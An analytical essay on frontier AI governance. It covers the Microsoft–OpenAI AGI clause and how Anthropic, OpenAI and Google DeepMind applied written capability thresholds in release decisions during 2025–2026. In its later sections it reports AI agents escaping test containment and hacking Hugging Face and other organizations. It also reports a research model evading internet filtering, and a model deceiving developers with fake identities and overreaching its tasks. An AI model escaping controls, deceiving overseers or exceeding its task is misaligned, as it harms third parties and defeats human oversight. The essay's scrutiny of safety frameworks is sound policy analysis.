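The firms' bankers disagreed just as widely about OpenAI's value. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued the company at between $122 billion and $177 billion, whereas Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. Each estimate favored the bank's client, since a lower valuation would give Microsoft a larger share of the company for the same investment. The gap may reflect a sincere disagreement about what was fair, or banks may normally open negotiations this way.

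Evidence of shading is equally hard to interpret. In the months before the October agreement, Microsoft added Anthropic's models to its Office software and a competing model from Musk's company to its cloud, while OpenAI bought computing power from Oracle. These moves could mean that the partners had stopped trying to please each other, but Microsoft had reason to look for other suppliers even if it felt well treated. Nadella had worried about depending on OpenAI since at least April 2022, when he wrote in an internal email that Microsoft might become "the next IBM". The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* traces Microsoft's later efforts to build its own models to this fear.

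Bartling and Schmidt's experiment compared traders who had a contract with traders who had the same fallback but no contract, and no such comparison exists for Microsoft and OpenAI. The clause determined both what each firm could threaten and what each could feel it had been promised, so both explanations predict that it would influence the outcome. The firms also settled the clause in one package with the shares, the cloud spending and OpenAI's freedom to work with others, so nobody can calculate what Microsoft gave up for its new rights.

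Private documents might show a negotiator refusing a profitable offer because it broke with what the original deal promised, which would be hard to explain by bargaining power alone. Musk's lawsuit has made more than 200 documents public, but his lawyers selected many of them to show that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission. They had little reason to look for evidence that negotiators felt wronged over a license.

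### Did capability force the changes?

The case that AI progress drove the renegotiations begins in the summer of 2025. According to Futurism, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman believed OpenAI was close to being able to declare AGI. Nadella doubted that anyone could reach such a milestone. Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause from the contract, according to OODA Loop's summary of the same report. When the firms announced the April amendment, they attributed the change to the "rapid pace of innovation". By 2025, executives were arguing about a threshold that had seemed remote in 2019. The expert panel looks like a response to a capability that tests could not clearly place above or below that threshold.

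Microsoft's real concern is whether OpenAI will declare AGI, with or without good reason, which explains why it might pay a lot to escape the clause even though Nadella doubts that AGI is coming. Suppose that access to models after AGI is worth 100 to Microsoft and that granting it would cost OpenAI 100. If OpenAI sees a 60 percent chance of AGI during the contract, it will want at least 60 for granting access. If Microsoft considered only the chance of AGI itself and put that at 10 percent, it would offer at most 10, and the clause would stay. But if it puts the chance of a declaration at 70 percent, it will offer up to 70 and the two can agree. The reports fit this explanation. Windows Central's *OpenAI may prematurely declare AGI to cut ties with Microsoft* described the concern in its headline and added that Altman had admitted that current technology wasn't built for AGI.

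Corporate events explain the timing better than AI progress does. The October agreement was part of a restructuring that OpenAI could not complete without Microsoft, and investors were waiting for the result. The restructuring would have forced the firms to revisit the reported profit definition even if AI had made no progress that year. Six days after the deal closed, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business.

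The April amendment also came soon after OpenAI made deals with Microsoft's competitors. In February, OpenAI made Amazon the exclusive outside distributor of Frontier, its platform for managing AI agents, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the arrangement but took no legal action. Foley thinks that with the amendment, Microsoft mainly approved what OpenAI was already doing. GeekWire reported that Amazon offered a preview of OpenAI's models less than 24 hours after the amendment. It also noted that the firms announced the amendment on the morning jury selection began in Musk's case, in which Microsoft's influence over OpenAI was a central issue. Analysts quoted by Foley gave commercial reasons too, including regulators' concern about lock-in and Microsoft's wish to reduce its exposure to OpenAI.

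The February statement is the strongest evidence against a capability surprise. The firms publicly reaffirmed the definition of AGI, then removed it from the revenue share within two months, and neither cited a new model or test result as the reason. They could have had private reasons, and better models may well have attracted the investors and cloud providers whose deals created pressure to change the contract. But the public record fits a simpler explanation, that Microsoft wanted to change the clause because it feared a declaration of AGI, and OpenAI's need for money and partners gave it the opportunity.

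## Release decisions when a model came close to a written threshold

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their threshold before anyone had to decide whether a model had crossed it. Developers with safety frameworks have had to decide this for particular models, often shortly before a release. Anthropic has explained its decisions in the most detail, including where it was still unsure after testing.

### Claude Opus 4

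Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model needed level 3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic compared what such people could achieve with the model against what they could achieve with the online resources available in 2023, given funding and up to a year.

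One of the main tests was a controlled trial, which Anthropic described in its Claude 4 system card, the safety report released with the models. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25 percent and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk.

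Opus 4 scored below the threshold, but the trial was too small to establish that with confidence. Anthropic reported a margin of 13 percentage points on each average. If the internet group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the uplift would have been 63/22, or about 2.86, which is above the threshold.

The other results were mixed. On one long virology task, Opus 4 scored 0.83, above the 0.80 that Anthropic counted as a sign that a model had crossed the threshold. On another it scored 0.72, in a middle range that required more study. It outperformed experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of Anthropic's cutoff of 27. Deloitte's specialists found that the model substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon but made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

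Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and released the model with level 3 safeguards on May 22, 2025. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 the same day with level 2 safeguards, after measuring an uplift of 1.70 and judging that model to be below the threshold. *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, by Perrigo, quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, who said Opus 4 was too close to the threshold for Anthropic to rule out that it was risky, though the company was not claiming to know that it was.

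Anthropic's policy required it to treat an unclear case as a crossing, and it did. It could have pointed to the 2.53 and argued that the model had passed. This is some evidence that developers won't always read ambiguous results in their own favor. But Anthropic had also made the decision easier for itself. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had started to put the safeguards in place before any of its models needed them. In the earlier calculation, this makes C, the loss from declaring a crossing, small, so even a modest probability of danger would have been enough to justify declaring one.

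### The security standard that changed eight days earlier

Version 2.2 had taken effect on May 14 and mainly narrowed the list of people whom level 3 security had to stop. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new one excluded all insiders compromised by a state and all "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defined as people who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covered employees without such access.

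Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that help for amateur weapon makers becomes a serious danger when many people can use a model without its safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It said the few employees who might be able to steal a model would add little to the risk. The same security standard also applied to the threshold for automated research, but Anthropic said the main danger there was sabotage by the AI system inside the company, which does not require theft.

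One critic doubted that the change was small, because outsiders did not know how many employees had this kind of access. If most technical staff had it, the standard no longer covered most of the people best placed to steal a model. It might also protect less well against outside criminals, who often break in by taking over an employee's account. The critic also thought theft mattered for automated research, since a less careful group could use a stolen model to speed up its own work.

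The timing also raised suspicion, because the policy required level 3 security as soon as Anthropic could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. If the company reached that conclusion before May 14, while its security met only the later standard, it might have been in breach until it changed the text. The critic acknowledged innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep. He also thought that somewhat weaker security for Opus 4 did little harm in itself. His main complaint was that outsiders could not tell which explanation was true.

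Either way, the amendment suggests that the written standard constrained Anthropic to some extent. A company that thought its policy meant nothing could have released the model and ignored any mismatch between the policy and its practice. Anthropic seems to have wanted the two to match, which in Hart and Moore's terms is a concern for the letter of an agreement. The critic still judged the company by the earlier text, as Hart and Moore's model predicts. But if the old standard would have been expensive to meet, the episode also shows how easily a developer can remove a mismatch by changing its policy instead of its security.

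Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, raised a different objection, that Anthropic had withdrawn a 2023 promise to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. Anthropic withdrew the promise in March 2025, less than two months before it released Opus 4, saying that dangerous capabilities do not naturally arrive in matching levels. A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated, and the company later added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for level 4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered warning tests for level 4, and that these were still missing. The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could update the policy at any time, saying that changes had to go through its board.

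Kaplan had said that Anthropic might return Opus 4 to level 2 if further tests cleared it. Instead, according to its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic went on to require level 3 safeguards for any model with general capabilities similar to or greater than those of Opus 4. It reserved the costly weapons-planning trial for weaker models that might qualify for level 2. Opus 4 became the standard for later models even though nobody had shown that it crossed the threshold, and Anthropic was still significantly uncertain how much risk Opus 4 and its successors posed.

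Anthropic changed some of the safeguards. It gave less priority to one form of monitoring it had described in 2025, because the results were not useful enough to act on. It also allowed a large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from the filters. But Anthropic disclosed these changes and compared them with what it had said before, so its earlier description still affected what it felt it had to explain.

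### Could Claude Opus 4.6 replace a junior researcher?

The next threshold in question was Anthropic's AI R&D-4, which covers models that can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have needed level 3 security, which it already had, and a written case that it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing harmful goals of its own to an acceptable level.

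By early 2026 Anthropic could no longer tell from its automated tests whether a model had crossed a written threshold. It reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had passed most of them. In one, the model had to make low-level code run faster. It achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task, and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert about 40 hours. The experimental scaffold more than doubled the same model's result, and Anthropic could not know what the model would achieve with a still better one.

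Yet the model narrowly failed an easier test, solving an average of 21.24 of 45 real programming problems against a pass mark of 22.5. A fixed pass mark shows clearly whether a model passed a test, but it was hard to say what the two results together implied about whether the model could replace a researcher.

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked sixteen technical staff whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolds and tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the last five. It reported that they had been considering an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection, and that ultimately none of the sixteen believed the model met the threshold.

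Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but placed it in a "gray zone" and said the case for this conclusion was weaker than for any previous model. It thought it highly likely that models in the near future could cross the threshold. Anthropic also acknowledged that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 to fix the software that tested it. It did not think this had created a significant risk, but a model with harmful goals could in principle use such access to hide its abilities.

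METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious problems with the survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50 percent. If all sixteen people had estimated 45 percent, they would all have chosen it, and Anthropic would have reported the same result. In the questionnaire, Anthropic told staff that their answers would help it rule the threshold in or out, and asked about abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. It followed up only with the five people whose answers implied a higher risk, which could have biased the results, although METR saw no sign that the company had pressed them. One of them never directly answered the key question, even after the follow-up.

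METR also thought Anthropic was asking about the wrong danger, because progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI systems did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction of research.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe through automated research was very low, based partly on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated an important field. That public record did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. Much of the evidence needed for a release decision can therefore come from the release itself, which is a serious problem for any threshold meant to prevent harm in advance.

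### A report that the threshold did not require

Anthropic had decided that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, so it was not required to produce the written case about harmful goals. It still published one on February 10, 2026. When it released the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that compliance would not depend on a difficult and subjective judgment about researchers. Even before that promise, Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) examined the same danger for Opus 4, which the company had placed below the research threshold.

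Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* judged the risk from Opus 4.6 to be "very low but not negligible". Anthropic argued mainly that models trained in the usual way were unlikely to acquire consistent harmful goals, that its tests had found no such goals, and that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests. It allowed that the model might still act harmfully in some narrow situations, and relied on monitoring and security to contain that risk. METR reviewed an unredacted version in March and thought that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, but that more analysis would help in some places.

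This report is the strongest example of a threshold influencing conduct without being triggered. Anthropic prepared it specifically to meet the standard that would have applied if the model had crossed the threshold. Alternatively, the company may have wanted to study sabotage for its own reasons and found the threshold a convenient format. The report was also a fairly light burden, since it did not require Anthropic to delay the model.

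Two weeks later, as models approached the threshold based on an entry-level researcher, Anthropic removed it in version 3.0 of the policy. It kept a threshold close to AI R&D-5, the next level up in version 2.2. In version 2.2, a model crossed AI R&D-5 if AI progress over one year matched two years of average progress between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated that average at 35 times per year in effective compute, so two years would multiply effective compute by 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000. Version 3.0 also described compressing two years of progress from that period into one.

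The new threshold was also hard to define. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the progress of AI capabilities, though readers could have taken the words to mean doubling the productivity of researchers. Twice as much research effort may produce less than twice as much progress. In July, Anthropic gave a new example in which a baseline of 9 times per year doubled to 9 × 9, or 81 times. It also began comparing progress with the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Anthropic can measure past progress, but it must also estimate how fast AI would have advanced without AI's own contribution, which no test can measure.

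Anthropic kept part of what crossing the old threshold required. Williams and Freund note that when its models have opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, Anthropic still commits to reporting on their capabilities and its monitoring, but it no longer promises to make a case that the risk is acceptable.

### Biology tests and a moving cut-off

For more advanced weapons, version 2.2 had a threshold called CBRN-4. A model crossed it if it could substantially help a state weapons program with moderate resources. Concretely, it had to enable a team with the skills of recent biology PhDs to approximate a world-class, state-backed weapons team. Anthropic expected such a model to require level 4 safeguards, which it had not yet specified, so declaring that a model had crossed CBRN-4 would have been a much larger problem for the company than declaring that it had crossed the threshold for junior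 researchers.

Opus 4.6 passed several of the tests that Anthropic had used to show that models were safely below this threshold. It was the first Claude model to exceed the lower cut-off on all six computational biology tasks, and it beat the expert baseline on a separate test of biological data analysis. But more than a dozen specialists who questioned it found that, although it was fast at summarizing research and suggesting ideas, it was overconfident, invented references and failed to produce consistently original insights.

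Anthropic's strongest reason to think that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold came from a trial in which experts with doctorates had to write a complete laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Deloitte's grading scheme listed eighteen possible critical failures, and fewer failures meant a more dangerous model. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had said that an average below 4.5 failures would be an important signal of increasing capability. For Opus 4.6 it lowered the cut-off to 1.8, arguing that this better represented the obstacles people face when physically carrying out a complex protocol.

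| Model | Time allowed | Average critical failures | Distance above old cut-off (4.5) | Distance above new cut-off (1.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 | 2.1 | 4.8 |

The new cut-off did not change the verdict on these three models, which were on the safe side of both, but it left much more room for the next one. A model whose users averaged 3 critical failures would have set off the old signal but not the new one. Anthropic disclosed the change and its reason, and the new figure may well be better. But the company left the wording of the threshold in its policy unchanged, so anyone who checked only the policy would have missed the revision. The differences in time allowed also make it hard to say whether Opus 4.6 was really less helpful than Opus 4.5.

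Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was below the CBRN-4 threshold and released it with level 3 safeguards, but acknowledged that the case was less clear than it would like. It had limited knowledge of who might attempt a CBRN attack and which skills they lacked, partly because it could not access some relevant information. More tests of the same kind could not fully remove that uncertainty, and a laboratory trial that Anthropic had supported was inconclusive.

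Anthropic then rewrote the threshold twice, in version 3.0 and in version 3.3, which took effect on May 26, 2026. To meet the version 3.3 threshold, a model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist whom a team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic assumes the team has millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from top programs, and it compares the model's help with that of the best AI available in 2023. The model must help the team at every stage, from designing the weapon to spreading it.

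Anthropic said it revised the threshold to "better track the threat model of concern" and did not cite a particular model or test result. The revision partly returned to the 2025 definition, which also covered whether a model could close the gap between recent graduates and the world's best experts. The old threshold may have influenced the new one, or Anthropic may simply still consider scarce expertise the main obstacle. The new wording describes the danger more precisely, but it may not be easier to apply, because a test of whether a model can replace a rare specialist is likely to be slow, expensive and hard to run safely.

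### High levels at OpenAI and alerts at Google DeepMind

Two months after the decision about Opus 4, OpenAI faced a similar one. Its Preparedness Framework rates a model High in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. In the July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but it treated the model as High and activated the corresponding safeguards. In August it took the same precaution with the reasoning version of GPT-5.

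In February 2026, OpenAI again applied the High level, this time to GPT-5.3-Codex for cybersecurity, but the company and a watchdog group disagreed about which safeguards the text required at that level.

Google DeepMind deals with uncertainty by setting an alert level below each of its main thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. A model first reached an alert level in 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro did well enough on tests of whether it could help with cyberattacks to suggest that a later version might soon reach the critical level. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the critical level, released it, and planned to test more often and speed up work on safeguards. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert level for helping with weapons of mass destruction, and the company released it with additional safeguards while continuing to study the risk.

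An alert gives staff who are unsure a definite step to take other than ignoring a result or declaring a full crossing. Anthropic's checkpoint for software tasks has a similar purpose. But an alert also creates a second boundary to argue about. A company that reports an alert can keep saying for a long time that its models have not reached the level above, and outsiders may find that judgment no easier to check than before.

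### Survival in text, action and influence

The table applies the three senses of survival to the main cases. The entries about influence are inferences from what the companies did later.

| Case | Text unchanged? | Prescribed action taken? | Later influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, weapons help for novices | Threshold yes; security standard narrowed eight days before release | Yes, under the narrowed standard | Strong signs: level 3 became the norm for similar or stronger models |
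| Claude Opus 4.6, junior researcher | Yes at release; removed later that month | Not required, but Anthropic published the report | Some signs: reporting on sabotage continued |
| Claude Opus 4.6, advanced weapons | Threshold yes at release, but a test cut-off had moved; rewritten in February and May 2026 | Not required, because Anthropic declared no crossing | Weak signs: the May wording resembles the 2025 one |
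| ChatGPT agent, weapons help for novices | Yes | Yes, as a precaution | Some signs: same treatment for GPT-5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cybersecurity | Yes, but its meaning was in dispute | Disputed | Unclear |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, weapons alert | Yes at release | Extra safeguards and further study | Unclear |

The best support for Hart and Moore's view comes from Opus 4 and the sabotage report. Anthropic kept safeguards for Opus 4, a model it had never shown to be dangerous, and extended them to later models. With the sabotage report, it met a standard it had just decided did not apply. Both actions are what one would expect if people still judge themselves by the old terms.

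The same cases also fit the view that companies weaken or drop thresholds once meeting them becomes burdensome. Anthropic later described the cost of its level 3 safeguards as reasonable, and writing a report is less of a burden than delaying a release. The narrower security standard fits this view particularly well if the old one would have been hard to meet. The removal of the research threshold fits less well, because Anthropic was already producing the report that crossing it would have required. The next level's requirement for security against states gave Anthropic a much stronger reason to rewrite that part of the policy.

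The changes to the biology and research thresholds are also what defenders of revisable thresholds would expect, because the old tests no longer gave useful results and Anthropic replaced its definitions with ones it thought described the dangers better. Their view is weaker at explaining the security amendment, which Anthropic did not attribute to a new finding, and the timing of the changes, since each threshold changed after a model had come close to it.

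None of these developers announced that one of these thresholds had delayed a release, so the cases do not include the situation in which the three views disagree most. The evidence also comes mostly from the companies, which chose the tests, set the cut-offs and decided what to publish. Anthropic could even have blocked publication of METR's review of the research threshold, although it did not remove anything.

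A better test would compare Anthropic with a developer that had an equally capable model but no such history, as in the invented comparison between Alder and Birch. The critic of the security amendment suggested a rough version of this. In May 2025 he thought that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to cross Anthropic's weapons threshold, but had much weaker safeguards. If he was right, something about Anthropic led it to use stronger safeguards. That could have been the written threshold, but it could also have been Anthropic's current rules, its leaders, or staff who may have joined because they cared about these risks.

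## Release decisions when the danger lay outside the written thresholds

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to offer to the general public. The model could find zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers, and could exploit them without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives these skills as the main reason for the restriction. Anthropic gave access only to selected organizations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. In a footnote, it said that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

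### A danger that the policy had stopped mentioning

Anthropic's policy contained no cyber threshold. Version 2.2 had named cyber operations only as a capability to watch, and version 3.0 dropped even that. A cyber threshold is hard to write because the skill that lets an attacker exploit a flaw also lets a defender find and repair it, so restricting every model above some level could keep useful tools from defenders. But Anthropic could have written a threshold that addressed this problem, for example by requiring that defenders get access for a period before any general release.

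Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, the same day Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its own staff. The company had been working on the new policy for a year, so the timing may be a coincidence. Within six weeks, Anthropic withheld a model mainly because of a capability that its policy no longer mentioned.

The policy's written thresholds would not have stopped a general release of Mythos Preview. Anthropic thought that the risk from new chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if anyone could use the model. It also concluded, with less confidence than for any previous model, that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold for automated research. The model had improved faster than the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed this to factors other than AI speeding up its research.

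One reading is that the policy failed, because thresholds are supposed to identify dangers in advance and none covered this one. The policy therefore had no written criteria for which safeguards would be enough to lift the restriction. Anthropic said it was developing safeguards for its next generally available models, but people outside the company had no earlier standard for judging whether those safeguards were sufficient.

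On the other reading, years of working under the policy had accustomed Anthropic to testing a model, discussing the results and explaining its decision in writing before a release. It applied those habits to a danger the policy didn't cover. For the first time, it published a full system card for a model that few people could use, Mythos Preview. It also held its first 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely, because it worried that the model might damage internal systems.

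The second reading is plausible, but Anthropic also had reasons unrelated to its policy to hold the model back. Its launch partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, which make some of the most widely used operating systems and browsers. Releasing a model that criminals could use to attack those products would have angered them and possibly led to lawsuits. A developer without a safety framework might have made the same choice.

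This also weakens the evidence from Claude Opus 4. If Anthropic holds back even when no threshold applies, it might have kept strict safeguards on that model without a threshold.

### A required discussion that may have come late

One written term did apply to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic may have broken it. If the company publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report, Version 3.0 required it to publish a discussion of how the new model changed that report. It also had to publish one within 30 days of determining that a model it used internally posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic published the discussion on April 7. A critic argued in *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* that this was probably too late.

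The stronger complaint is about the term "public deployment", which the policy did not define. By April 7, many of the launch partners had been using the model for several weeks. In the system card, Anthropic seemed to treat the April 7 announcement as a release that required a discussion, although access was still limited to selected organizations. The critic could see no principled definition under which this release was public but the earlier one to partners wasn't.

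The 30-day rule is harder to apply. Staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when the discussion appeared, but the 30 days began only when Anthropic determined that the model posed significant additional risks, and the policy set no time limit for making that decision. If Anthropic decided on March 9 or later, it met the deadline. It may also have concluded that the rule didn't apply. It described the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and readers can disagree about whether such an increase is significant. On April 2 the company reworded the rule to measure additional risk against models in an earlier Risk Report instead of its public models. The critic noted that this change came too late to affect a 30-day period that had started in February.

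Nobody speaking for Anthropic replied in the comments below the post. One commenter defended the company, arguing that a deployment is public only if ordinary people can use the model, and that the puzzling passage in the system card might be left over from an earlier draft. Another commenter, tired of such defenses, wrote that Anthropic should stop making ambiguous promises if it did not want people to hold it to promises it never meant to make.

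### OpenAI's agents caused harm during a test

OpenAI had a written threshold for cyber capability, but it had not yet rated any model Critical when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July during an internal test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the full risk. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

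Thresholds depend on tests to show when a model has become dangerous, but here the test itself caused the harm. At the High level, the Preparedness Framework mainly covered release, and OpenAI promised not to deploy a model until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. As summarized here, the framework also required such safeguards during development only at the Critical level, whether or not OpenAI planned a release. OpenAI has another written standard, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which overlaps with this one and covers models subject to the EU AI Act. But the Critical-level requirement, the best-known rule for dangerous models in development, did not yet apply to any of the models involved.

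On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra might be Critical. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had decided the night before that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework.

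Anthropic had reported a broadly similar capability in April but had no threshold for it. It restricted outside access to Mythos Preview, while its own staff continued to use the model widely. OpenAI's written term affected a model still in development. This suggests that a threshold can change when a company acts and which activities it restricts, even if the company would have been cautious anyway. The comparison is rough because OpenAI acted only weeks after its agents had attacked another company, which would make almost any developer more careful.

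### New rules after the break-in

OpenAI's wider slowdown went beyond what the threshold required. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models were aligned. OpenAI cited both the break-in and the early results on Astra as reasons, but only the Astra results concerned a written threshold.

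On August 18 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework and described the rules it was already using. It had previously not monitored every training run or internal use in which a model had access to tools. The rules now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6-Sol. OpenAI had rated Sol High, not Critical, so the rules extended protection during development to models below its top threshold. If the monitoring detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

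Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. It also reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the misbehavior that might make such a pause necessary. That view is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's admission, reported in TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), that its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organizations.

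On September 20, soon after OpenAI set its August rules, an internal research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and used it to ask an outside chatbot for help with a research question. According to TechSpot, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the run did not shut down automatically as it should have, and staff took another two and a half hours to stop it by hand. If this alert was of the most serious kind, the August rule required staff to pause the run about two hours earlier than they did.

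OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and tool use for all its most capable models until October 1. The August rules covered when to stop a suspicious activity but not when to stop the company's other frontier work, so OpenAI had to use its own judgment to set the scope of the suspension and the conditions for ending it. Those conditions were further adversarial testing and confirmation that the fixes worked. OpenAI also decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model that had escaped.

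During the suspension, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a formal practice. It described safety cases, structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, as an "aspirational north star".

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on November 18 and separated the company's safeguards into those for research, staff use and outside release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now takes place offline, and a run stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The September incident appears to have shaped these rules,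 since they address both the escape and the failed shutdown.

### A model that fell short of the bar

On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had planned to introduce the model in October, in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that it showed high levels of deception and tended to do more than it was asked without checking back.

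Jain's phrase implies that a standard already existed, but the reports of her statement mention no published pass mark. A capability threshold like the Critical level doesn't quite fit the problem either, because deception and overreach are tendencies, not capabilities. The framework may still have influenced the decision, because a model with Critical hacking skills needs strong safeguards, and a tendency to deceive makes those safeguards less reliable. OpenAI could have decided for that reason, or because it had become more cautious after a summer of incidents.

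OpenAI's release of the earlier GPT-6 Astra makes it even harder to tell what standard the company applied. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the earlier model made unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models had. Among other things, it created fake identities to deceive developers. The model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. Astra 6.1 may have been considerably worse, or OpenAI may have raised its standard between the two decisions.

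OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while working on the faults it had found. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the company again judged for itself whether the model was safe enough.

The table separates what companies had written down before these decisions from what they decided when the problem arose.

| Decision in 2026 | Standard written beforehand | Left to judgment |
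|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview (April) | None for cyber capability in its Responsible Scaling Policy | Whether to restrict it, and for how long |
| OpenAI slows work on Astra (August 7) | Critical threshold for cybersecurity | Whether the evidence could rule out a crossing |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning (August) | Critical threshold, for Astra only | How to respond to the break-in, and the length of the pause |
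| OpenAI suspends work on its most capable models (September 20 to October 1) | August rules on alerts, for the run that escaped | Whether to stop other work, and when to resume |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | An internal bar, with no pass mark in the reports | Where the bar was, and whether the model met it |

Only the August 7 decision rested mainly on a published capability threshold. In the other cases, the companies held back even though their published thresholds did not clearly require it. A developer that notices a danger its policy doesn't mention and releases the model anyway may have no written duty to tell anyone, so the known cases probably make developers look more careful than they are.

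### What people expect from a silent contract

Hart and Moore's model suggests that a party can feel entitled to restraint even if no term requires it. In the model, a contract with no price permits every price, and each side feels entitled to the one it likes best. If the written thresholds omit a danger, each side could likewise feel entitled to the release decision it likes best.

Suppose that Alder's contract with its customer doesn't mention hacking, and a model with dangerous hacking skills arrives. The firms could agree on any delay from zero to ninety days, and each day is worth $0.2 million to the customer and costs Alder the same amount. The customer feels entitled to ninety days and Alder to none. If Alder waits thirty days, the customer is aggrieved by the missing sixty days, or 12 million, and Alder by the thirty it gave up, or 6 million. Their aggrievement adds up to 18 million,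 and would do so at any other length of delay, since

0.2(90 − d) + 0.2d = 18.

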